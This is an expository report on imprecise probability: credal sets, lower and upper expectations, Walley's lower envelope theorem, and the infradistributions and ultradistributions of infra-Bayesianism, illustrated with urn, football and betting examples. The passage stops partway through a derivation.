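# Credal sets and ultradistributions: representing an agent's uncertainty by sets of probabilities

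## Why might an agent hold a set of probability distributions instead of one?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's uncertainty. On the standard Bayesian account of rational belief, an agent has exactly one distribution, and so an exact probability for every event it considers. Many philosophers and statisticians think evidence usually doesn't support that much precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the question of what probability a person should assign to the world being more than four degrees warmer by 2080. If the answer is 0.75, it is hard to say why 0.7497 would be wrong.

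An agent with a credal set keeps every probability distribution that its evidence leaves open and reasons with all of them at once. The study of such models is called imprecise probability, and the models are used by philosophers, statisticians, economists and engineers. Ultradistributions, introduced in the 2020s, generalise credal sets in a form that suits reasoning about losses.

### One distribution, and how evidence changes it

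A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number of at least 0, and the numbers add up to 1. An event is any set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of their numbers. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, 20 black and 40 yellow, and someone draws one ball without looking. Then P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = 2/9 and P(yellow) = 4/9, and the event "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9.

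To make a decision, an agent also needs a number for how good each outcome would be, called the outcome's utility. A payoff function gives the utility received in each possible state, and its expected value is the average of those utilities, weighted by probability. A bet that yields 9 if the ball is black and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 9 × 2/9 = 2. Some authors use losses instead of utilities. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so minimizing expected loss is the same as maximizing expected utility.

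Bayes' rule covers the arrival of evidence. When an agent learns that an event E has occurred, its new probability for X is

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

If the person at the urn reports that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red rises from 1/3 to (1/3) / (5/9) = 3/5. Counting balls gives the same answer, since 30 of the 50 non-yellow balls are red.

The rule also applies to hypotheses about the urn. Suppose the agent thinks the urn holds either 20 black and 40 yellow balls or 40 black and 20 yellow, and its prior (its probabilities before any draw) gives each composition 1/2. The first ball drawn is black, which has probability 2/9 under the first composition and 4/9 under the second. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 1/9 and 2/9, and dividing by their total, 1/3, gives new probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. These calculations need a prior, and the case for credal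 sets begins with situations in which the agent has no good way to choose one.

### An urn with unknown contents

Take an urn of 90 balls in which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Write t for the probability of drawing black. The possible distributions are then

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = t, P(yellow) = 2/3 − t,

with t anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The evidence fixes the probability of red exactly and leaves t open. Black and yellow each range over the interval from 0 to 2/3, but they do not range independently, because whatever one gains the other loses. A pair of intervals omits that link, which is one reason to work with the set of distributions itself.

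A Bayesian will want a prior over t, and the natural candidate is the uniform one, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. The average value of t is then 1/3, so black is as probable as red. This prior has consequences that nothing in the description of the urn supports, even though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. It implies a probability of 1/4 that black balls make up no more than a sixth of the urn. It also fixes how fast the agent should learn. Suppose the agent draws a black ball and puts it back. Under the uniform prior, the average of t² is 4/27 and the average of t is 9/27, so the probability of black on the next draw rises from 1/3 to (4/27)/(9/27) = 4/9.

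A different prior would suit an urn filled by tossing a fair coin to choose the color of each of the 60 balls. It also gives a probability of 1/3 that the first ball drawn is black. But it puts nearly all its weight on compositions close to 30 black and 30 yellow, so after one black ball the probability of another is only about 0.339. An agent who knows only that 60 balls are black or yellow hasn't been told that either story is true.

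Appealing to symmetry doesn't settle which prior is uniform either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument by Chandler that uses pairs of quantities describing the same thing in different units. For example, the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose we know only that the time is between 1 and 2, in units that make the rate 1 divided by the time. A uniform prior over the time gives probability 1/2 to times below 1.5, which correspond to rates above 2/3. A uniform prior over the rate gives those same rates probability 2/3. Ignorance about one quantity is surely ignorance about the other, yet no single distribution is uniform over both. The set of all distributions treats both descriptions alike.

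A related complaint is that a single probability leaves out how reliable the estimate is. Erik Quaeghebeur's lecture course *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) compares a coin that has landed heads once in two flips with another that has landed heads a million times in two million. The usual estimate for both is 1/2, although the second estimate is far more reliable. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the difference shows up in how the probabilities would change with new evidence, much as the two priors for the urn diverge after one black ball. For a bet on the next flip, however, both coins still get 1/2, so the reply gives no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested one.

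Some consider the uniform prior an overreach, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey was willing to adopt it as "a precise characterization of my uncertainty", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The disagreement is over whether an agent may reasonably decline to do so. Uncertainty that an agent does not reduce to a single probability distribution is called Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, and a credal set is a way to represent it.

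### What makes a set of distributions a credal set

A credal set is a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions, though usage varies. Quaeghebeur requires only that the set be non-empty, and treats closed convex sets as the computationally convenient case. We can picture the set as a committee in which each member has a complete and precise opinion, and the agent believes whatever the members agree on. In the urn example, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but they disagree about the probability of black.

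A closed set contains its own limits. If the urn's set left out t = 0 but kept every positive value, it would contain the distributions for t = 1/100, t = 1/1000 and so on, but not the distribution they approach, so the set would have no smallest probability of black.

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. If p and q belong to the set, so does αp + (1 − α)q for any α between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a ball is drawn from an urn with 20 black balls or one with 21. The probability of black is then 20.5/90, which no single urn of 90 balls can give. The 60 balls allow only 61 values of t, and convexity fills in the rest of the interval from 0 to 2/3.

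Suppose a reliable informant says that one of the two uncertain colours accounts for at least 45 of the 60 balls, but doesn't say which. Then t lies either between 0 and 1/6 or between 1/2 and 2/3. This set fails the test because mixing t = 1/6 and t = 1/2 in equal parts gives t = 1/3, which is in neither range.

A convex set with infinitely many members can sometimes be described by just a few of them, its extreme points, which are the members that are not mixtures of other members. The urn's set has two extreme points, t = 0 (no black balls) and t = 2/3 (no yellow balls), and every other member is a mixture of these two. If each distribution over three colours is drawn as a point in a triangle, the urn's set is a line segment with the extreme points at its ends.

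Credal sets arise from ordinary data as well as from puzzles. In an example from Quaeghebeur, a blood test cannot distinguish group A from group B. In a sample of eight people, five are A or B, one is AB and two are O. If we take the sample's frequencies as probabilities, the probability of group A can be anything from 0 to 5/8, with group B making up the rest of the 5/8. The missing information matters for choosing between two treatments whose effectiveness depends on blood group. If all five people are A, the second treatment has the higher expected effectiveness, 0.4875 against 0.425. If all five are B, the two values are reversed and the first treatment is better. Another kind of credal set contains every mixture that gives a weight of, say, two-thirds to a distribution the agent partly trusts and the remaining third to any distribution.

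### The dispute over mixtures

The usual argument for convexity comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought of a credal set as a state of conflict between opinions. An agent torn between distributions p and q has suspended judgement, and Levi held that it should not rule out any resolution in advance. He wrote that weighted averages of p and q "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". The tutorial *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* likewise describes the convex hull (the original set plus all its mixtures) as the set of permissible resolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Levi did not make very clear why linear averages, and only those, should count.

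One objection is that mixing lets in distributions nobody thought possible. The informant at the lopsided urn has excluded an even split of black and yellow, and the convex hull puts t = 1/3 back. A defender can answer that the mixture is the opinion of someone who finds two lopsided compositions equally likely, not a claim about how many balls there are, and that it agrees with the even split only about a single draw. If the ball is returned between draws, the evenly split urn gives two black balls a probability of 1/9, or 4/36. The mixture of t = 1/6 and t = 1/2 gives the average of 1/36 and 9/36, which is 5/36. No mixture of lopsided urns matches the even split on two draws, so an agent who models sequences of draws can take the convex hull without readmitting what the informant excluded.

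The same sum reveals a second problem, which is harder for the defender to answer. Within each composition the two draws are independent, so the colour of the first makes no difference to the probability of the second. In the mixture they are dependent, because drawing a black ball first makes a mostly black urn more likely. That dependence is sensible for an urn, but less so when the members of the committee disagree about how likely two events are and all agree that the events are independent. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has one distribution that gives X and Y probability 1/3 each and another that gives them 2/3 each, with X and Y independent under both. Their equal mixture gives X and Y probability 1/2 each. Independence would then require a joint probability of 1/4, but the mixture gives 5/18, so averaging has removed the independence that the two distributions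 shared.

Quaeghebeur finds the same difficulty by starting with a separate credal set for each of two variables. He combines every member of one set with every member of the other to form joint distributions in which the variables are independent, then shows that the variables are not independent in an equal mixture of two of these distributions. A convex set containing those two distributions must also contain their mixture, so an agent that wants every member of its set to treat the variables as independent cannot, in general, have a convex set.

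Whether the set is convex matters only for some decision rules. The expected value of a bet under a mixture always lies between its expected values under the distributions being mixed. Adding mixtures to the set therefore doesn't change the lowest and highest expected values, and an agent that uses only those can assume the set is convex without changing its decisions. Other rules can lead to different decisions for a set and for its convex hull, so an agent that uses one of them must decide whether to include the mixtures.

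### From Knight to infra-Bayesianism

The distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as insurers do with large groups of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Unlike later writers, he thought "there is no difference for conduct" between the two when only a single case is at stake, since a person forms an estimate and treats it like any other probability.

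Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, challenged the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage had derived a single subjective distribution for every rational agent. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people deliberately choose in ways that fit no probability distribution. One involves an urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, where people choose this way even though each choice concerns a single draw.

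Levi built a theory of belief on sets of distributions, in a 1974 article and then in his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He used a set to represent an agent that is clear about its own beliefs and judges that the evidence warrants no exact probability. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, he complained that Bayesians confuse this with a case they can easily accept, in which a person has an exact degree of belief but can't measure it exactly, as with a length and a poor ruler.

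Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) arrived at sets of distributions through betting prices. Bruno de Finetti had earlier assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, which forces each bet to have one fair price and so one probability. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built a full statistical theory without it. An agent may refuse to pay anything for a ticket worth 1 if the ball is black, and also refuse to sell one for less than 2/3. The formal appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the theorem that an agent's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. The prices do not determine the set uniquely, since a set and its convex hull yield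 the same prices.

Infra-Bayesianism, a later line of work that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, came out of AI safety research. It concerns agents that must learn about a world too complicated for any of their exact hypotheses to be true. Its hypotheses use credal sets and more general objects in place of single distributions. Ultradistributions come from this work. They evaluate losses by their upper expectation, which is the highest expected value rather than the lowest.

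## What is a lower expectation, and how is it calculated?

An agent with a credal set has a separate expected value for each distribution in the set, and for most bets those values differ. The lower expectation of a payoff function is the smallest of them and the upper expectation is the largest. For a credal set C and a payoff function f,

lower(f) = the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in C,

upper(f) = the maximum of E_p(f) over all p in C,

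where E_p(f) is the expected value of f under the distribution p. Walley's names for the two quantities are "lower prevision" and "upper prevision".

Suppose a bet on the urn of 90 balls pays nothing for red, 3 for black and 6 for yellow. If t is the probability of black, the expected value of the bet is

(1/3 × 0) + 3t + 6(2/3 − t) = 4 − 3t.

Since t ranges from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectation is 2 (an urn with no yellow balls) and the upper expectation is 4 (an urn with no black balls). Every number in between is the expected value under some member of the set. The agent has no opinion about which of these numbers is more likely to be right, because the members of a credal set have no weights.

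Someone on the other side of this bet has payoffs of 0, −3 and −6. Their expected value is 3t − 4, which ranges from −4 to −2. Changing the sign of the payoffs has turned the lowest value into the highest, and the same thing happens with any payoff function:

upper(f) = −lower(−f).

So an agent that knows all its lower expectations knows its upper expectations too. Because of the same identity, it makes no difference whether a theory uses utilities or losses. The bet above has a lower expected utility of 2. Written as losses, its payoffs are 0, −3 and −6, and its upper expected loss is −2. The option with the highest lower expected utility is therefore also the one with the lowest upper expected loss.

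### Extreme points and linear programmes

The urn has only one unknown, so its lowest expected value is easy to find. For larger credal sets with finitely many states, it is enough to check the extreme points. Every member of the set is a mixture of extreme points, and the expected value under a mixture is never below the lowest of the values being mixed. For the urn, this means calculating the bet's expected value at t = 0 and t = 2/3 and taking the lower one.

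Quaeghebeur uses this method on a credal set for someone who only partly trusts a distribution. The trusted distribution gives blood groups A, B and O probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. It gets a weight of two-thirds, and the remaining third can go to any distribution. At each extreme point, that whole third goes to a single blood group, which gives (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A payoff of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for O has expected values of 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at these points, so its lower expectation is −1/2. A quicker way to calculate the lower expectation for sets of this kind is to add two-thirds of the expected value under the trusted distribution to a third of the worst payoff. Here that gives 2/3 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/2.

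For some credal sets, a known list of points is enough to calculate the lower expectation. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), the set can be the convex hull of several models' predictions of an item's label. The lower probability of a label is then the lowest probability any model gives it.

In other cases the agent starts with judgements and not with a list of distributions. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines someone who makes three judgements about a football team: it is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. Let w, d and l be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. To find the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a draw, we

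minimise w − d

subject to w ≤ 1/2, w ≥ d, d ≥ l, l ≥ 0 and w + d + l = 1.

This is a linear programme (the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear), so standard software can solve it. Here the credal set is a triangle, so we can also solve it by hand by checking its corners. At one corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2, so w − d is 0. At another, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each, so w − d is 1/4. At the last, all three results are equally likely, so w − d is 0 again. The lower expectation is therefore 0 and the upper expectation is 1/4.

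A linear programme is the better method when a set has many extreme points. Suppose there are 20 outcomes and the agent knows only that none has a probability above 1/10. Each extreme point gives 1/10 to ten of the outcomes and nothing to the others, and there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten. The linear programme has just 20 unknowns and 41 constraints. (In this case the answer is simply the average of the ten lowest payoffs.)

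### How lower expectations behave

A lower expectation has four basic properties:

- If g pays at least as much as f in every state, then lower(g) ≥ lower(f).
- For any positive number k, lower(kf) = k × lower(f).
- For any constant c, lower(f + c) = lower(f) + c.
- For any f and g, lower(f + g) ≥ lower(f) + lower(g).

The first three lines also hold for an ordinary expected value, and a lower expectation inherits them from the distributions in the set. Doubling the payoffs of the urn bet doubles its expected value under every distribution, so the range of 2 to 4 becomes 4 to 8. Adding 1 to every original payoff moves the range to 3 to 5. The rules for scaling and constants can fail for the more general hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that these hypotheses add an offset to the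 probabilistic part.

Lower expectations differ from ordinary ones in the last property, superadditivity. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is black has a lower expectation of 0, because the urn may have no black balls. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is yellow also has a lower expectation of 0. But someone who holds both bets receives 1 if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the value of t, so the pair has a lower expectation of 2/3. This is more than the sum of the separate lower expectations because the worst case for one bet is an urn without black balls, the worst case for the other is an urn without yellow balls, and no urn that fits the evidence lacks both.

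The general proof starts with a distribution p in the set that gives f + g its lowest expected value. Under p, f is worth at least lower(f) and g is worth at least lower(g), so lower(f + g) is at least lower(f) + lower(g). The two sides are equal only if one distribution in the set is worst for both f and g. For example, an urn without yellow balls is worst both for the bet that pays 0, 3 and 6 and for the bet on yellow. The lower expectations of these bets are 2 and 0, and the lower expectation of the two together is 2.

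An ordinary expectation uses only one distribution, so the values always add up exactly: E(f + g) = E(f) + E(g). If t is known to be 1/3, for instance, the bets on black and yellow are worth 1/3 each and the pair is worth 2/3. Lower expectations can add up to less than the lower expectation of the sum, while upper expectations can add up to more than the upper expectation of the sum. When t is unknown, the bets on black and yellow each have an upper expectation of 2/3, for a total of 4/3, but the pair has an upper expectation of only 2/3.

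### Lower expectations as buying prices

Walley interpreted lower(f) as the highest price at which the agent would buy f, and upper(f) as the lowest price at which it would sell f. Buying f at a price c leaves the agent with f − c, whose lower expectation, lower(f) − c, is positive when c is below lower(f). The agent at the urn would therefore pay anything under 2 for the bet with payoffs 0, 3 and 6, and would sell it for anything over 4. At prices between 2 and 4 it is not committed to either trade, whereas de Finetti's theory requires one price for both.

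The agent will pay any amount below the highest price, but Miranda points out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the theory leaves open whether the agent will pay the highest price itself. The payoffs must also be in units of utility, or in sums of money small enough that utility is roughly proportional to money. For this reason, Jack, the contestant in Miranda's main example, has already won 50,000 euros on a television show before he starts to bet.

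Jack is about to draw a ball from an urn that may contain green, red and black balls. The show offers him two prizes that depend on the colour. One pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The other pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack is willing to pay 5,000 euros for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he can end up paying 10,500 euros for both and winning at most 10,000. He loses money whatever he draws, so his prices are irrational.

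Prices can also be inconsistent without leading to a certain loss. Suppose Jack would pay 5,000 euros for the first prize and 4,000 for the second, but wouldn't sell the second for less than 6,000. If he buys the first prize for 5,000, he gains 5,000 on green, breaks even on red and loses 5,000 on black. If he sells the second prize for 5,000, he gains 5,000 on green, breaks even on red and loses only 4,000 on black. The sale is better than the purchase on black and equal otherwise, so if he would accept the purchase, he has no good reason to refuse the sale. Prices are coherent if they have no such inconsistencies, which requires Jack's lowest selling price for the second prize to be at most 5,000 euros.

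Coherence also constrains how Jack values bets he hasn't yet priced. A third prize pays 2,000 euros for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Jack can't lose by paying 2,000 euros for it, but his price for the second prize commits him to paying more. If he bought a fifth of the second prize at his stated price, he would spend 800 euros and receive 0, 1,000 or 1,800, for a net result of −800, 200 or 1,000. If he bought the third prize for 2,800 euros, his net result would be −800, 200 or 1,200. The second purchase is at least as good as the first for every color, so he should be willing to pay 2,800 euros for the third prize.

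His earlier prices don't commit him to paying any more than this. If the urn is one-fifth green and four-fifths red, the first prize is worth 6,000 euros on average and the second is worth 4,000, so both of his earlier prices are reasonable. The third prize is then worth exactly 2,800. We get the same number whether we combine trades that Jack accepts or look for the worst distribution that fits his prices.

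An agent who is offered several bets may need to consider them together, because pricing each one separately by its lower expectation can lead the agent to turn down a good combination. At the original urn, an agent who prices each bet separately would refuse a bet on black for 0.1 and then refuse a bet on yellow for 0.1, even though the same agent would pay up to 2/3 for the two together.

### From lower expectations back to credal sets

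Jack's prices determine a set of distributions, although he never mentioned one. The set contains all the distributions under which the first prize is worth at least 5,000 euros and the second at least 4,000. This connection is general. Any rule that assigns a number to every payoff function and has the four properties above is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set, a result known as Walley's lower envelope theorem. A lecture from NC State (2022) gives the theorem for upper expectations, with the inequality for sums reversed.

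Walley uses three conditions: the scaling rule, superadditivity, and the requirement that lower(f) is at least the worst payoff of f. The other properties follow from these. For example, if g pays at least as much as f in every state, then g − f never pays less than 0, so lower(g − f) ≥ 0. Superadditivity then gives lower(g) ≥ lower(f) + lower(g − f) ≥ lower(f).

With finitely many states, the proof needs only one fact from geometry, that a flat surface can separate a convex set from any point outside it. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) attributes this to Minkowski.

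A closed, convex credal set C can be recovered from its lower expectation. Let M be the set of all distributions p such that E_p(f) ≥ lower(f) for every payoff function f. Every member of C is in M, by the definition of a lower expectation. Suppose a distribution q is not in C. Since C is closed and convex, a flat surface strictly separates q from C. Such a surface consists of the distributions that give some payoff function a particular expected value, so there is a payoff function f with a lower expected value under q than under any member of C. Because the separation is strict, E_q(f) < lower(f), so q is not in M. Therefore, M and C are the same set.

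In the urn example, the distribution that gives probability 1/2 to red and 1/4 to each of the other colours fails the test for a bet against red, because it gives the bet an expected value of 1/2, which is below the lower expectation of 2/3.

If the original set is closed but not convex, this construction returns its convex hull. For the informant's lopsided urn, that hull is the credal set the agent had before the informant spoke. The agent has learned something about the urn, but the lower expectation of every bet on a single draw stays the same.

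For the other direction, let L be a rule with the four properties, and again let M be the set of distributions p with E_p(g) ≥ L(g) for every payoff function g. M is closed and convex because each inequality is linear in p. We will show in three steps that for any payoff function f, some member of M gives f an expected value of exactly L(f).

1. Let h = f − L(f). By the rule for constants, L(h) = 0. Let U be the set of payoff functions to which L gives a positive number. Scaling and superadditivity make U convex, and h is outside it. So we can find weights for the states, not all of them 0, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at least 0 for everything in U and at most 0 for h. (The dividing surface can pass through the origin because U contains every positive multiple of its members.)

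2. None of the weights is negative. Every payoff function that is positive in all states is in U, so if a state had a negative weight, a large enough payoff in that state would make the weighted sum negative. Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a probability distribution p.

3. For any payoff function g and any ε > 0, L gives g − L(g) + ε the value ε, so this function is in U. Its expected value under p is then at least 0, which means that E_p(g) ≥ L(g) − ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, E_p(g) ≥ L(g), and p is in M. The first step also gave E_p(h) ≤ 0, or equivalently E_p(f) ≤ L(f). Together these make E_p(f) equal to L(f).

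The theorem gives some independent support to credal sets. Someone who finds the idea of a set of distributions obscure may still accept the rules for prices, and anyone whose prices follow those rules behaves as if they had a credal set. The theorem doesn't show that the person has such a set in mind or determine which credal set the evidence supports.

### Why bounds on events are not enough

The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. In the urn, black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, and red has 1/3 for both. For a single distribution, the probabilities of events determine the expected value of every bet. Miranda explains that an agent cannot replace a credal set with the lower and upper probabilities of every event, because lower expectations are not additive.

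Suppose a spinner has three sectors that take up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the circle, in clockwise order. Someone has put the labels 1, 2 and 3 on the sectors, and the spinner pays the number on which it lands. If the labels could be in any order, there are six possible distributions over the labels, and the credal set is their convex hull. If we know that the labels run clockwise but don't know where they start, only three of the six remain:

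(1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

Their convex hull is a smaller credal set, but it gives the same bounds for every event. In both sets, the probability of each label ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and that of each pair of labels from 1/2 to 5/6.

The lower expectations of the payment are different. The expected payment is 2 + P(3) − P(1), which is lowest when label 1 has a large sector and label 3 a small one. If any order is possible, label 1 can have the sector of 1/2 and label 3 the sector of 1/6, so the lower expectation is 2 + 1/6 − 1/2 = 5/3. If the labels run clockwise, label 3 can't have the smallest sector when label 1 has the largest, because the smallest sector comes right after the largest and would have label 2. The lower expectation is then 11/6. Someone who recorded only the bounds on events wouldn't know whether to pay up to 5/3 or up to 11/6 for a spin.

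Keeping only the bounds on each event's probability also loses comparisons between events. In Walley's football example, the three judgements imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3. These bounds allow the distribution (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), in which a draw is more likely than a win, although the person judged a win to be at least as likely as a draw. That judgement is equivalent to saying that a bet that pays 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw has a lower expectation of at least 0. If we keep only the bounds, the bet's lower expectation falls from 0 to −1/6. Walley shows that the lost information also affects conditional probabilities.

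Two credal sets can give the same probability bounds for every event but different lower expectations for a bet. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) compares two descriptions of a bag of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. In the first, at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. In the second, there are equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles. Both descriptions give the same bounds for every event. But a bet that pays 1 for blue and loses 1 for yellow has a lower expectation of −1/2 under the first description and an expected value of exactly 0 under the second.

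Even when the bounds on events do determine the credal set, combining them as if they were ordinary probabilities can give the wrong bounds on an expectation. Walley considers two coin tosses that are each fair but may depend on each other in any way. The second toss might always match the first, for example, or always differ from it. The expected number of heads is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 under every distribution in the set. With a single distribution, we could also find this number by adding the probability of at least one head to the probability of two heads. If we do the same with lower probabilities, we get 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, and with upper probabilities we get 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. This method is called the Choquet integral. Its lower figure is too low because it adds minimums from two different distributions. At least one head is least likely when the tosses always match, and two heads are least likely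 when they always differ.

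## What is an ultradistribution, and how is it related to a credal set?

A credal set gives every payoff function a lowest and a highest expected value. An infradistribution gives only a lowest value and an ultradistribution only a highest, and both replace each probability distribution with a list of weights that need not add up to 1, plus a fixed amount of utility. Every credal set corresponds to one infradistribution and one ultradistribution, but some infradistributions and ultradistributions correspond to no credal set.

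The word "ultradistribution" can mislead, because an agent that uses one is an optimist if it applies it to utilities but a pessimist if it applies it to losses.

### Measures with an offset

A measure m gives each state a number of at least 0, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers can have any total. For a payoff function f, multiply each state's payoff by its number and add up the results to get m(f). An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b), where b is a number of at least 0. Its value for f is

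m(f) + b.

We can also write m as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution and λ is the total mass of m. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls λ the "scale" and b the "offset".

For example, suppose an urn holds 30 balls of each colour, but with probability 1/4 the organiser will cancel the draw and pay the agent 0.4 instead. A bet with expected value E(f) if the draw happens is then worth 0.75 × E(f) + 0.1. The a-measure gives 1/4 to each colour and has an offset of 0.1, so a bet that pays 1 for black is worth 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. In infra-Bayesianism, offsets usually come from observations. They represent the value of possibilities that an observation has eliminated, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plan.

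An infradistribution is a set H of a-measures. Its value for a payoff function is the lowest that any of them gives:

E_H(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H.

When there are finitely many states, H must meet four conditions:

- H is closed and convex.
- If H contains (m, b), it also contains (m, b′) for every b′ greater than b.
- The scales of the a-measures in H have an upper limit.
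- E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 are the payoff functions that pay those amounts in every state.

Kosoy and Appel's original definition covered only payoffs between 0 and 1, and it required measures that can take negative values. This report uses their later definition, which works for any bounded payoffs.

The second condition, upper completeness, adds infinitely many a-measures to the set but doesn't change the value of any bet, because raising an offset never lowers a minimum. It ensures that two sets with the same value for every payoff function are the same set. Those values depend only on the minimal points, the a-measures whose offsets cannot be lowered without leaving H. The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* stores only the extreme points among these, just as the extreme points of a credal set are enough to calculate its lower expectation.

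To see how an infradistribution can differ from a credal set, suppose the ball will come from one of two urns, and the agent has no probability for which. One holds 30 red and 60 black balls, and the draw is certain to go ahead. The other holds 30 red and 60 yellow balls, but the organiser will cancel the draw with probability 1/2 and pay the agent 1. Listing the colours in the order red, black, yellow, the two a-measures are

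(1/3, 2/3, 0) with offset 0, and (1/6, 0, 1/3) with offset 1/2.

A bet that pays 1 for black is worth 2/3 under the first a-measure and 1/2 under the second, so its lowest value is 1/2. A bet on red is worth 1/3 or 2/3, so its lowest value is 1/3. Together the two bets are worth 1 or 2/3, so their lowest value is 2/3. This is less than 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, which could not happen with a credal set, because its lower expectation is superadditive. The scaling rule also fails. Doubling the payoff for black raises the first value to 4/3 but leaves the second at 1/2, because that value comes entirely from the cancellation payment. The lowest value therefore stays at 1/2.

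An agent can combine infradistributions in two ways, depending on what it knows. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the ball comes from the urn of unknown composition or from an urn with 30 balls of each colour. The agent can average the two values of a bet on black, 0 and 1/3, to get 1/6. The set that gives these averages contains every equal mixture of an a-measure from one infradistribution and an a-measure from the other. If the agent knows nothing about how the organiser chose the urn, it takes the union of the two sets instead, and the bet is worth the lower of the two values, 0.

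### What normalisation does

The requirement that E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1 preserves a property of probability distributions, under which a guaranteed payoff of 1 has an expected value of 1. For the a-measures in the set, this means that the smallest offset b must be 0 and the smallest value of λ + b must be 1.

A set that meets the other conditions but not this one can usually be rescaled. We subtract E_H(0) from every offset and then divide every measure and offset by E_H(1) − E_H(0). The new value of f is

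(E_H(f) − E_H(0)) / (E_H(1) − E_H(0)).

For the single draw with a 1/4 chance of cancellation, a payoff of 0 has the value 0.1 and a payoff of 1 has the value 0.85. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.75 × E(f) + 0.1 and dividing by 0.75 gives E(f). This correctly removes the effect of the possible cancellation, which adds the same amount to the value of every bet and shrinks all differences between bets by the same factor, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one bet to another.

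Offsets matter when they differ within the set. For example, if two distributions μ and ν both have a scale of 1/2 and have offsets of 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, normalisation subtracts 0.2 from each offset, then doubles the scales and the remaining offsets. This leaves μ with offset 0 and ν with offset 0.2. The agent still gains 0.2 if ν is the right distribution, so ν is the worst case for a bet only if the bet's expected value is more than 0.2 lower under ν than under μ.

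Normalisation fails if E_H(0) = E_H(1), since it would require division by 0. This happens when H contains an a-measure whose measure is 0 everywhere and whose offset is the smallest in the set. All bets with non-negative payoffs then have the same lowest value, so the agent's choice among them doesn't affect the worst case. Bayes' rule fails similarly when conditioning on an event of probability 0.

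### From sets to concave functions, and back

A credal set and its lower expectation determine each other, and the same is true of an infradistribution and the rule E_H that assigns a value to every payoff function. With finitely many states, a rule E comes from an infradistribution exactly when it has these properties:

- If g pays at least as much as f in every state, E(g) ≥ E(f).
- E is concave: for any p between 0 and 1, E(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pE(f) + (1 − p)E(g).
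- E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1.
- There is a fixed number K such that changing every payoff by at most ε changes E by at most Kε.

Concavity replaces superadditivity and the scaling rule, which together imply it. In the example with the two urns, a bet that pays 1/2 for either red or black has a lowest value of 1/2. As concavity requires, this is at least the average of the lowest values of the separate bets on red and black, which is 5/12, even though superadditivity fails.

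E_H is concave for much the same reason that lower expectations are superadditive. The a-measure that is worst for a mixture of f and g need not be the worst for f or for g.

For the other direction, we start with a rule E that has the four properties and collect every pair (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ E(f) for all f. For a given measure m, the smallest offset that works is

b = the largest value of E(f) − m(f) over all payoff functions f.

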